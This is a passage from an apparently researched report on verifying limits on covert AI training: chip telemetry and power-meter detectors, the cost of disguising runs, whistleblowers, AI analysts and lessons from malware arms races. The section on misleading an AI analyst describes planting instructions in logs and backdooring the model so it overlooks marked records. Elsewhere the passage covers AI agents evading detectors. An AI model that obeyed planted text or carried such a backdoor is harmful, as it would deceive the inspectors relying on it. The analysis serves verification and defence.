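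With a complete and honest reference, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran the detector continuously over a day of recordings. It raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows, taken a second apart, looked unusual. The day included 188 usable episodes of training hidden among inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The detector caught all of them, typically within three seconds.

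The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and generated text for only about 28 minutes. It raised no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate of up to six an hour. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would mean about 270,000 a day across 100,000 chips.

How well the detector works depends on its reference. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Such a detector is useless, but inspectors would notice the fault immediately.

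A corrupted reference is more dangerous because the detector can stop raising alarms. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, a minute and a half in total, to the 340 windows used to set the threshold. Training then made up 5% of the set, so the threshold, which was set above the scores of 95% of the windows, rose to the level of the training scores. Detection of the best-disguised run fell to zero, with no extra alarms on permitted work to warn the inspector.

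Inspectors might test the detector on known training runs. In this case the test would have falsely reassured them, because the detector still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. Kimpson concludes that the test examples must resemble permitted work as closely as real disguised training would. Inspectors would therefore still need sample disguises to test the detector, even if they had hoped to do without them.

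They would also have to be sure that the chip did nothing else while they recorded the reference. Kimpson compares this to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template came from a real warhead. One visit would not be enough, because a short reference from a single day flagged 29% of the same kind of text generation on other days.

### Learning what is forbidden or what is allowed

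A detector is harder to fool if it has learned to recognise a site's permitted work rather than training itself. The cheater then has to make the hidden run resemble the particular job the operator declared, instead of any workload other than training.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) tested a detector that had learned only from training runs of Llama models. The detector recognised the training of Qwen, another model family, as similar, while inference and the training of an image model looked clearly different. This suggests that language-model training produces a recognisable pattern. But such a detector clears any activity that doesn't resemble its examples, so a cheater benefits from making training look unusual. Kimpson's detector would flag the same activity as suspicious because it is unusual.

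Kimpson compared the two approaches on the same recordings. Both detectors caught all 188 episodes, but the one that had learned from labelled examples of training raised three false alarms during the 28 minutes of text generation, while the other raised none. The detector with the false alarms had the advantage of learning on the same chip it would monitor, which a treaty inspector might not be able to arrange.

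The two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published did much worse when Kimpson applied them to the new recordings, which came from the same model of chip. Their hardened detector caught all three runs of one difficult disguise, but labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other, trained without disguised examples, flagged only 2.4% of prompt reading but missed the best-disguised run entirely. An inspector who relied on the published 97% accuracy would not have expected either result.

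When a detector learns only permitted work, an alarm shows only that the operator ran something undeclared. Kimpson's detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during harmless non-AI work that was missing from the reference. This approach would suit a site that serves a few models in much the same way every day. At a cloud company with thousands of customers, inspectors would have to record each new type of job to avoid constant alarms. Inspectors could use the permitted-work detector to raise alarms and a detector trained on forbidden work to decide which to investigate first.

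Kimpson's 99.9% is also not directly comparable with the weaker results from the other two experiments. Kimpson's AI model had only 168 million weights, while the smallest that Gargiulo and Kulp used had 4 billion. Kimpson did not test the disguise that had worked best against both earlier detectors, or adapt any disguise to the new detector. The scores for unusualness also overlapped slightly, with permitted work scoring up to 0.68 and training and other undeclared work scoring as low as 0.66. A longer list of permitted jobs would probably widen the overlap.

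### Disguises designed by AI

People designed the disguises in all three experiments. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test in which AI agents searched for ways to disguise training. The reported detection probabilities therefore apply to disguises that a few researchers devised in limited time, and a state with capable AI could try far more of them.

The closest evidence comes from chip design. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes an AI agent that hides malicious circuits in a chip's design. A detector scores each attempt, and the agent uses the score to revise the design until it passes. The agent evaded the detector 83% of the time. Another system altered circuits to hide them from software that spots pirated designs, and succeeded in 90% of test cases. The altered circuits often took up less space than the originals.

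These results make it plausible that AI could find better disguises for training than people have, especially with access to the detector's scores. With five-second recordings, one chip could test more than 17,000 variations a day. AI agents could also write code that controls the chip's individual operations. Rahman and Tajdari used standard training software for all their disguises and say they did not test this lower-level control.

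The comparison with circuits is limited because a circuit can often do the same job in a different arrangement, whereas hidden training still needs its backward passes and weight updates. AI might find disguises that reduce throughput by less than 28% to 69%, but the calculations would still use energy. A cheater would also have to check that the model was still learning properly, which takes much longer than five seconds.

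Inspectors could use the same AI agents to attack and retrain their own detectors. Rahman and Tajdari's experiment gives some reason to think this would help, because hardening worked every time against disguises the detector had seen. But they ran only one round in which the evader had inside knowledge, and they don't know whether more rounds would close the gap. A useful experiment would give AI agents a chip and a copy of the detector, retrain the detector after each round, and measure how often the next disguise escaped detection and how much it reduced throughput.

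AI might also find traces that inspectors do not yet measure. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) describes language models as a promising way to discover signals that computers give off unintentionally, but notes that nobody had studied this systematically. Each additional signal gives a cheater something else to hide. For example, a disguise that works against a probe on one chip would also have to get past a power meter for the whole data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested the power-meter approach in simulation.

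## Detecting training at a data centre's power meter and the cost of hiding it

A meter on a data centre's main supply cable can reveal training because the chips work in step. In each iteration, thousands of chips calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, roughly once a second. If 10,000 chips varied independently, their fluctuations would mostly cancel and add up to only about 100 times one chip's. When the chips rise and fall together, the total is 10,000 times one chip's. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, report that the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. The power company Dominion found a rhythm of about 0.4 cycles a second in a year of its grid records and at first mistook it for a stability problem, according to Cheerla (2026), in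 *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*

### Following a rhythm that drifts

The rhythm of a real training run drifts because every iteration waits for the slowest chip, and chips can overheat or network links become congested for seconds to hours. A test for one steady frequency then loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues used a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research for following a faint signal whose frequency wanders.

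The tracker takes five minutes of meter readings and cuts them into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds. In each slice it measures how strongly the power oscillates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the typical level in that slice. The results form a grid of time against frequency. The tracker then finds the highest-scoring path across the grid, taking one frequency per slice. A path earns points for passing through strong oscillations and loses a point for every step up or down in frequency between slices. A real rhythm stays strong as it drifts, so a path that follows it usually outscores one that jumps between random peaks.

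There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but the tracker needs fewer than 20,000 comparisons because at each slice it stores only the best path to each frequency. It flags training if the best path's average score is above a threshold that only 1% of lawful windows exceed.

Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker on simulated power readings. A large training run used most of the power in half of the five-minute windows, and inference used most of it in the rest. Both halves also included some small training jobs. When the operator did nothing to hide the large runs, the tracker caught all of those with little or moderate drift and 96% of those with the most drift, at a 1% false-alarm rate. A test for a steady frequency caught 98% of runs without drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

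The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, for a given false-alarm rate, the best possible test compares how probable the readings would be under training with how probable they would be under lawful work. A real inspector can't run this test, because it requires knowing both probabilities exactly. Kimpson and colleagues approximated it for their simulated data centre, and it caught every training run. The tracker's detection rate was never more than four percentage points lower, so a better detector could add little against an operator who isn't hiding the training.

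The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When readings were averaged over a full second, each one blended a whole cycle of high and low power into one number, and detection fell to 32%. A meter that reads twice a second is far slower than the probes that researchers clamp to single chips, but much faster than the electricity records that inspectors would use to check declarations.

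### Eight kinds of hiding

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated an operator who knew exactly how the tracker worked. They tested eight ways of hiding the training run, across 46 settings, including irregular timing, softer rises and falls in power, and mixing it with other jobs. In 43 of the 46 settings, the tracker still caught at least 95% of windows. Random pauses between iterations hid up to 24% of windows, but made training take 2.6 times as long.

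Only extreme variation in the amount of work per iteration defeated the tracker. One version hid 55% of five-minute windows and another 73%. The chips stay busy, so the operator loses no throughput.

The operator instead gets less learning from the same amount of compute. Before each weight update, training averages the corrections calculated from a batch of examples. A larger batch gives a more reliable average, but with diminishing returns. In a standard formula, a batch of size B makes B/(B + N) of the progress that an unlimited batch would, where N depends on the model and its data. Kimpson and colleagues measured N at about 14 in their own training runs. At that value, increasing a batch from 8 to 64 would take eight times the compute but make only about 2.3 times the progress, so a schedule with some very large batches wastes much of its compute.

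They measured this waste by training a small language model with and without the disguises. The disguise that hid 55% of windows required 267% more compute to reach the same result. The one that hid 73% required 93% more, or 81% more after they adjusted the training settings to suit it.

### Watching for a whole day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. A disguise that hides training from the tracker in 73% of them would have about a 1 in 10³⁹ chance of escaping detection all day if the windows were independent. In the simulations, however, 13% of runs escaped detection for a whole day.

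The alarm thresholds differ, which explains a little of the gap. With a 1% false-alarm rate per window, a lawful data centre would set off about three false alarms a day, so Kimpson and colleagues used a rate of 0.1% for whole runs. The inspector keeps a running score and multiplies it after each window, by about 35 if the window looks more like training than all 5,000 lawful windows used for comparison, or by about 0.7 if it looks ordinary. The inspector raises an alarm when the score passes 1,000. If the windows at a lawful site are independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1%, however long the inspector watches.

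Even this stricter test would easily catch a run that showed up in 27% of its windows, because the run would set off about 78 window alarms a day instead of three. But the 27% is an average over very different runs. Runs with a rhythm between about 0.9 and 1.3 cycles a second showed up in only 1% to 7% of windows. Each run's rhythm stayed much the same all day, so a run that was hard to see in one window was usually hard to see in the next. Of 200 simulated runs, 15 showed up in 2% of windows or fewer, which means at most about six alarms a day. A lawful site would have six or more by chance on about 7% of days.

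The whole-run test caught 44% of these runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Watching for months would add little, because the running score did not tend to grow in 25 of the 200 runs. When runs used the disguise that hid 55% of windows, the test caught all of them within six hours.

The 87% is also an average over rhythms, and a cheater who knew how the detector worked could aim for one that is harder to detect. About 40% of the simulated runs should have fallen in the hardest range to detect. If all the undetected runs were in that range, the detector missed about a third of the runs there, and a cheater who aimed for it would face a detection probability nearer 67%.

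### What hiding would cost a large run

The extra compute is a useful measure of the balance between inspectors and cheaters because it shows what a cheater gives up for a lower chance of being caught. The table applies this measure to a run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that the United States temporarily required developers to report runs above that size. The times assume 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and the costs assume $2 per chip-hour.

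| Disguise | Extra compute | Total FLOP | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.00 × 10²⁶ | 29 days | $139 million |
| Hides 73% of windows | 93% | 1.93 × 10²⁶ | 56 days | $268 million |
| Hides 55% of windows | 267% | 3.67 × 10²⁶ | 106 days | $510 million |

The disguise in the last row adds more overhead and hides less, so a cheater has no reason to choose it. The relevant overhead is therefore 93%, or 81% with adjusted settings.

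A determined state could afford an extra $129 million. An undeclared building for the same chips would need about 120 megawatts and cost around $1.4 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, excluding the chips. Whether hiding is worthwhile depends more on the chance of being caught. Suppose discovery would cost the state $1 billion. With an 87% chance of being caught, hiding is worthwhile only if the state values the finished model at more than about $7.7 billion beyond its ordinary training cost. With a 67% chance, that threshold falls to about $2.4 billion. A government that expected a decisive military or economic advantage would probably put the value above both thresholds.

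The extra computation needed to disguise a training run is a greater burden for a state that is short of chips or time. If the state could use only 10²⁶ FLOP in total, the disguised run would produce a model equivalent to one trained normally with about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

These overheads come from a model with 30 million weights, trained on a single chip, and could be quite different for a large model. The batch formula had predicted an overhead of only 163% for the disguise that measured 267%. It also predicts a lower overhead when N is large compared with the usual batch, such as 53% if N were 128. Someone would need to repeat the test on much larger models before negotiators relied on the 93% figure.

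### Simulated power and lawful look-alikes

The power readings came from a model in Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). Ko and Zhu based the model on published measurements, including a drop of about 30% in power while the chips exchange results, but had no measurements from the newest data centres. Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference part themselves and did not check it against real readings. If real inference is more rhythmic than they assumed, the tracker will raise more false alarms.

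Some large runs may also have iterations too long for the tracker to detect. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives iteration times of one to ten seconds, and the tracker's range stops at about 3.3 seconds. Inspectors could extend that range by using longer slices.

A hidden run might also be a small part of a large site. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the tracker still caught every run that used 20% of the computing power behind the meter, the smallest share they tried. They did not test a share as small as the 5% in the earlier example of 5,000 chips among 100,000. Separate meters on smaller sections of the building would make such a run easier to see.

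Other equipment and lawful jobs can draw power in a rhythm similar to that of training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads other than training, including a power controller switching on and off and inference requests arriving at regular intervals. Even their more elaborate detectors flagged each of the five at least 97% of the time. No detector can tell apart two jobs that produce the same power readings. Inspectors could keep a list of known harmless rhythms at each site, but a cheater who saw the list could copy one of them. An alarm is therefore a reason to look more closely, perhaps with probes on individual chips.

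If an agreement allowed small training runs, inspectors would also need to know how much computing took place, which is hard to judge from total energy use. In their paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy used by an operation on one Nvidia A100 chip could roughly double depending on the numbers involved. An operator could do the declared work with numbers that need less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. In their tests, the hidden work reached 41% of the chip's capacity while the energy total still looked consistent with the declared work.

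Further checks could limit what an operator can hide to 5.9% of capacity. However, the inspector would have to know the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet verify from outside, and make assumptions about the hidden work. If the same limit applied at a site with 100,000 chips, the operator could still hide the work of 5,900 chips, more than the smallest project in the RAND scheme uses.

### Batteries and smoother power

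Data-centre engineers are already removing the regular power swings that training causes, for reasons unrelated to treaties. Large swings of this kind can damage generators and destabilise the grid, and ESIG's *Large Load Performance Requirements* (2026), from an association of grid engineers, recommends that grid operators forbid them.

Choukse and colleagues describe three ways to smooth the power swings. Software can give the chips extra work during the quiet phase, which slowed training by less than 5%. A chip setting can keep power above a minimum, which used 10.5% more energy in a simulation. Energy storage in the rack can absorb the swings without deliberately wasting energy. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, power supplies with built-in storage largely eliminated the fluctuations measured in a training test. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes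 a rack power supply that spreads sudden changes in power over thirty seconds or more.

All of these cost far less than 93% extra compute. If they flatten the signal enough, hiding from a meter at the edge of the site will become much cheaper, and lawful operators will have the same equipment.

In the simulations, removing half of the power swing near the training rhythm lowered detection by at most two percentage points. Removing 90% to 100% of it near the middle of the tracker's range cut detection to between 45% and 63%. Grid rules could require either amount. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* puts the main oscillation at about 25 megawatts for 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The American utility Southern Company allows 10 megawatts, according to Cheerla, so the site would have to remove about 60% of the swing. Draft rules in Alberta, which ESIG describes,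 allow a total change of only 0.16 megawatts, which would mean removing more than 99%.

Inspectors could put the meter between the storage and the chips, where the power swings remain. They could also meter the storage itself, since it has to charge and discharge in time with the training. When the storage is inside the rack, as in Nvidia's design, the meter has to go there too, which requires more access than a single meter on the supply cable. An agreement could require this access wherever an operator installs smoothing equipment.

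Moving the meter would not help if the chips themselves drew steady power. But in the simulations, the tracker detected every run when the operator raised power during the quiet phase, and Nvidia's chip setting still leaves a swing of at least 20% of the chip's rated power.

Less synchronised training would be harder to counter. Choukse and colleagues urge developers to explore it as a way to protect the grid, although existing methods can make models less accurate. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a loosely synchronised run, their more elaborate detectors caught between 47% and 100% of windows, depending on the detector. If developers solve the accuracy problem, ordinary training could lose much of the rhythm in power use that inspectors look for at the meter, and a cheater would no longer have to give anything up to hide it.

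## Secret projects, human sources and AI analysts

Some of the people working on a covert project know what it is, however well it disguises its power use. Whistleblowers may report it, as they did with Russia's state doping programme, and defectors may describe it after leaving the country. Employees may let something slip in an interview. An intelligence agency can also recruit a source who stays in the job and reports secretly.

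Baker and colleagues describe what a formal whistleblower programme might include. Employees would see some of their employer's declarations so that they could recognise a false one. They would meet inspectors regularly and in person, which makes it harder for a state to silence them. If every employee attends these meetings, attendance does not reveal who talked. Employees could also report anonymously and might receive a reward. Interviews would keep to a narrow, agreed set of questions to protect trade secrets.

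Such programmes mainly reach the staff of declared organisations. People at a covert site may not be on any list, although former colleagues might notice that they had left. For these sites, inspectors depend more on national intelligence agencies, which can work without the cheater's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies.

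### The chance that someone talks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) modelled how long a group can keep a secret, to show that a faked Moon landing would have been exposed long ago. Suppose N people know the secret, and each has a probability p of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Over t years, the chance of exposure is L = 1 − e^(−tφ).

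Grimes estimated p from three American secrets that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance, the Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The secrets lasted 6, 25 and 6 years respectively. Grimes assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, and calculated p from that. PRISM gave the lowest rate, 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about one person in 244,000 each year. The FBI case gave the highest, 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 4,100.

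At the higher rate, a project with 1,000 people has a 22% chance of a leak each year and a 66% chance over five years. The table gives the results for both rates.

| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure, lowest rate | Chance of exposure, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.8% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2% | 66% |
| 50 | 2 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.1% | 6% |

The two-year rows matter because a cheater needs secrecy only until the model is finished.

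The estimates of p depend heavily on who counts as knowing the secret. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, points out that Grimes treats every employee of an organisation as a conspirator. For the FBI case, Grimes counted 500 forensic staff, although only 28 agents worked on the discredited hair analysis. If only those 28 knew, the leak rate would be about 18 times higher, and a 50-person project would have a 63% chance of exposure over five years instead of 6%. Grimes chose large groups to make the estimates favour the conspirators.

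Grimes acknowledges that there is also a bias in the other direction. All three secrets came out, and including secrets that nobody ever exposed would lower the average rate. Ross adds that the argument can't rule out a small group that never needs new members.

The American insiders in all three cases could go to journalists or, in the FBI case, write hundreds of letters of complaint to their superiors. A government hiding a treaty violation could vet its staff, watch their homes and phones, and imprison anyone who talked, which would lower p. But Grimes's model leaves out discovery by outsiders, and foreign intelligence agencies would offer a covert AI project's staff money and a new life abroad. Nobody has measured how these effects balance, so the table is better for comparing large projects with small ones than for predicting whether a particular project would stay secret.

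### Replacing staff with AI

At Grimes's highest rate, a cheater who used AI to cut a project from 1,000 people to 50 would reduce the five-year chance of exposure from 66% to 6%. Whether AI helps the cheater here therefore depends on how many people it can replace.

AI already does a large share of the research at one leading company, Anthropic. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that it does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that this figure is for August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work entirely on its own. The estimate comes from about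 15,000 tasks sampled from company records, and Claude itself rated how far AI had automated them.

OpenAI's results are more uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems. The 79% success rate on training-run checks is especially relevant because watching a training run day and night would otherwise take several shifts of engineers. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still set priorities, judge results, and decide whether to scale up or pause.

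None of these figures measures how many employees a project could do without. Popular AI (2026) stresses in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the 3.1 measures how long agents run, not what they discover. Even if each agent workday replaced a human one, a project that needed 1,000 people would still need about 244, and its five-year chance of exposure at the highest rate would be 25%.

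A covert project might need fewer researchers than a commercial laboratory in any case, because it has no products to sell and can copy published methods. The contributors that Baker and colleagues counted include only 85 "core contributors" for GPT-4, 222 for Llama 3 and 712 for Gemini, although the companies define the term differently. At the highest rate, groups of those sizes would have a 10%, 23% and 55% chance of exposure over five years. With AI doing the routine work, a covert project could plausibly need fewer than 85 researchers.

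### The people a site still needs

AI research agents can't pour concrete, install transformers or replace a broken cable. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Ten posts for guards, electricians and technicians would need 42 people, leaving only eight in the 50-person project for research, management and holiday cover. Better robots could eventually reduce the number of people needed.

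Building a site takes more people than running it, but for less time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) extends the model to groups whose size changes by adding up the risk from each period. Suppose 500 people spend a year building a site and 50 then run it for four years. At the highest leak rate, the chance of exposure reaches 11% by the end of construction and 15% by the end of the fifth year. Most of that risk comes from the builders, and they are the workers AI has done least to replace.

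AI helps a cheater hide a forbidden workload from its own staff more than it helps hide a new building. Builders at an undeclared site may not know what the chips will be used for, and a cheater could tell them they were fitting out an ordinary company data centre. But inspectors mainly need the site's address, and an electrician who mentions an unusually large power supply in a warehouse has told them enough to justify buying a satellite image. At a declared site, the violation is in the software, so a guard or electrician may see nothing wrong.

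Tampering with verification equipment also takes people. An interviewee who had worked in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because the change needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

### Whether human sources become more important

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), published in March in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make human sources more valuable. Technical collection is getting cheaper, and anyone can now buy sharp satellite images and analyse them with AI, so such images give a country less of an advantage over its rivals. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, compares this with betting on horses. Gamblers who adopted statistical models in the 1980s made fortunes, but once every serious gambler had such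 models, the advantage came from human judgement again.

This part of the argument applies poorly to verification. Spies want to know more than their rivals do, while inspectors want to detect violations and lose nothing if other countries can detect them too. Cheap satellite images therefore help inspectors even if everyone has them.

Mulligan's argument about fakes is more useful. A state could use AI to generate ten fake phone calls for every important real one, each full of careful disinformation. If an agency intercepted all of them, only 9% would be real. Suppose a human source can recognise 90% of the real calls but mistakes 10% of the fakes for real. Among the calls the source picks out, 47% would be real. The source might not know what anyone said on the calls, and the interception couldn't show which calls were real, so each makes the other more valuable.

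Mulligan also expects people to trust electronic messages less, because AI can imitate voices and might help break encryption. Spies would then rely more on meeting in person or leaving material at an agreed place. This supports Baker and colleagues' proposal for regular face-to-face meetings between employees and inspectors.

AI also makes human sources harder to run. Cameras and small drones can follow a suspected intelligence officer all day, and software can identify everyone the officer passes. Mulligan thinks this has limits, because a security service can't investigate everyone in a city who drops a paper cup that might contain a message. It can still check every cup dropped by a known suspect. If a covert project has only 50 employees, a state could watch all of them closely. Cutting staff would then reduce both the number of people who might talk and each person's opportunities to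 do so.

False sources may also become more common. Someone with a plausible job title and no real access could use a language model to invent a career and a steady supply of secrets. An agency that believed such a person might accuse a state that is complying with the agreement. Mulligan suggests using AI to check whether sources work where they say they do and meet the people they describe.

But AI workers may be unusually willing to talk. Mulligan says many potential sources are troubled by their work, and some will care more about AI's dangers than about money or national rivalry. That concern could be stronger among people secretly breaking a safety agreement.

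Mulligan accepts that human-source intelligence as a whole loses value as fewer people have access to secrets, but treats this as a limit on where the argument applies. For verification, it is the central problem, because one more human source may be very valuable but impossible to find if AI does most of the secret work.

### What AI analysts can do for inspectors

AI can help inspectors most where there is more text than people can read. It can translate job advertisements, procurement notices and intercepted messages, and pick out the few that mention large cooling systems or unexplained orders for chips. It can also detect when several specialists stop publishing at about the same time.

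In August 2026, IT之家 reports, a live system at Anthropic checked more than a billion decisions made by the company's own AI agents and blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further examination, of which about 50 reach human reviewers. An inspectorate could sort a data centre's logs in the same way. But Anthropic monitors its own computers, whereas an inspectorate would read records supplied by an operator who might want to mislead it.

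AI also makes interviews more useful. If inspectors interview fifty employees, there are 1,225 pairs of accounts to compare, too many for a small team to check line by line but easy for software. Honest people misremember things, so if 1% of pairs contradicted each other innocently, inspectors would have about 12 such contradictions to look into. A cheater could use AI to write a consistent story and rehearse employees in it, although accounts that match too closely are also suspicious.

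Lie detection is probably less powerful than it looks. Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy by analysing their faces, but expects it to do worse outside the laboratory. Even at 98% accuracy, it would wrongly identify about 20 of 1,000 honest employees as liars, assuming it misjudged honest people and liars at the same rate. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

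### Inspection inside a sealed room

An AI analyst can read material that a state would never show a foreign inspector. Both sides would first agree on a question, such as whether any training run in a set of logs exceeded the FLOP limit. They would choose a model and record its hash, so that neither side could replace it unnoticed. The model would run on a computer that both sides had examined, in a guarded room with no outside connection. The operator would load the code and logs, and the computer would release only a yes or a no. Both sides would then watch someone erase or destroy the computer's memory.

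A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but twenty are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. If inspectors could ask whatever they liked, they could gradually work out a secret setting or the size of a model, so an agreement would need to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask them.

The AI can assess only the files it receives, so inspectors would still need meter readings or hashes recorded during the work to check that the operator had left nothing out.

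In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed small, jointly secured computing clusters among the things engineers still had to build, and called for pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to break the designs. Inspectors could also test the AI by mixing known violations into the files. If they planted 100 and the AI caught them all, they could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than about 3% of violations like those. They would learn little about how well it catches kinds of violation that nobody had thought to include.

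### Misleading an AI analyst

Language models can mistake text in a document for an instruction, so a cheater could plant text in a log or a piece of code to steer the AI analyst towards finding no violation. A human reviewer might notice the planted text, but in a sealed room nobody from the inspectorate sees the files. Inspectors could have software remove comments and other free text first, but they would lose some useful evidence.

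A hidden flaw in the model would be harder to find. Whoever trained it could have taught it to overlook any record that contained a particular mark. The model would then pass ordinary tests, because the mark would not appear in them.

A cheater could also overwhelm the inspectorate with false tips. Suppose inspectors receive 10 genuine tips and 10,000 fakes written by AI. A filter that keeps 90% of the genuine tips and rejects 99% of the fakes would pass 9 genuine tips and 100 fakes, so only about 8% of the tips that passed would be genuine. Tips given in person are much harder to produce in such numbers, which is another reason to keep meeting sources face to face.

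The two sides may also never agree on whose model to use. If each supplies its own, the inspected state's model might clear everything while the inspector's flags violations everywhere, and their disagreement would prove nothing. The states could choose a model from a third country, or train one together on data both had checked, but each would still worry that the other had found a flaw and kept it secret. In a more modest arrangement, a small team of human experts from both sides would take a closer look, in the same sealed room, whenever either model raised an alarm. The inspected state would have to let a few foreigners see some of its secrets, but only after an alarm.

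## What malware, spam, fraud and doping show about detection arms races

Nobody has yet tried to cheat on an AI treaty, so evidence about how cheating and detection might develop over decades has to come from older contests. Security companies, email providers, banks and sports testers have all spent years trying to catch opponents who adapt. Each contest can serve as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. The four have turned out very differently, so a forecast depends heavily on which one an AI treaty resembles.

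### Malware and the proof against perfect detection

Malware is software written to do harm. One type, the computer virus, spreads by copying itself into other programs. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) showed that complete defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of computer systems.

*Cure of Computer Viruses* argues that no detector can classify every program correctly. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. The program would infect nothing if the detector classified it as a virus, and would infect other programs if the detector classified it as harmless, so the verdict would be wrong either way.

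The proof has limited bearing on everyday detection. It shows that every detector gets some possible program wrong, but not how often it errs on the programs people actually write. A detector can also avoid misses by blocking every program it can't prove harmless, though it will then raise many false alarms. And the proof concerns judging a program by its code, whereas a security company can run a suspicious program on an isolated computer for a minute and see what it does, although malware can evade this test by waiting longer before it acts.

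An inspector who reads an operator's code faces the same limit, because no tool can work out everything that any possible code will do. Cohen's proof does not apply to a current probe, which records what a chip did. The probe's limit is how closely lawful work can resemble training.

In practice, malware detectors fail more because they become outdated than because of logical limits on what they can detect. Early antivirus software compared files with a list of known malware. Malware writers responded by making each copy slightly different, so companies began training software to recognise more general features. Malware writers adapt to that too. According to *Trident* (2026), they often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, which checks a file with many companies' detectors, and revise them until no detector flags them. A cheater with a private copy of an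 inspector's detector could test its concealment in the same way.

Researchers call the resulting mismatch between old training data and new malware "concept drift". *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) attributes it mainly to new functions, new disguises and adaptation to different computers. The usual remedy is to retrain the detector on recent samples labelled by experts, which works but takes a lot of the experts' time.

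Detectors catch much more malware when companies retrain them often. Suppose a detector catches 98% of new malware in its first month and three percentage points less in each later month. A company that retrains it once a year will catch about 82% on average, while one that retrains it every three months will catch 95%.

Companies often can't tell how much accuracy a detector has lost, because they don't know which of the new files are malware. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) therefore looks for changes in the files, though gradual changes are harder to notice than sudden ones. When the files have been labeled, *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) measures how many of the features that marked malware in the training data still do so a month or a quarter later. AI inspectors could watch for gradual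 changes in a site's meter readings in the same way.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers were using malware that changes its behaviour with AI while running. *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a post by a member of the group, gives two examples. The Russian hacking group APT28 used in live operations a program called PROMPTSTEAL, which queries a language model as it runs. PROMPTFLUX, which is still experimental, used Google's Gemini to try to rewrite itself and escape detection.

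By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing attackers' use of AI as industrial in scale. It had also found criminals exploiting a previously unknown software flaw with code it believes AI helped develop, according to *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026).

These findings show that AI helps people write malware. Defenders use AI as well, so the findings don't show that more malware gets through. *Trident*, for example, adds language models and records of a program's behaviour to the detector's evidence. Malware that depends on an outside AI service also has to contact that service, which gives defenders something new to look for.

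### Why mail filters work so well

Mail providers have done much better against spam. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) cites a detection rate of 99.9% for Google's filters. Early filters followed fixed rules, such as blocking certain words, and often missed spam when spammers changed their wording. Later ones learn from huge collections of spam and legitimate mail, and users add to these whenever they report a message.

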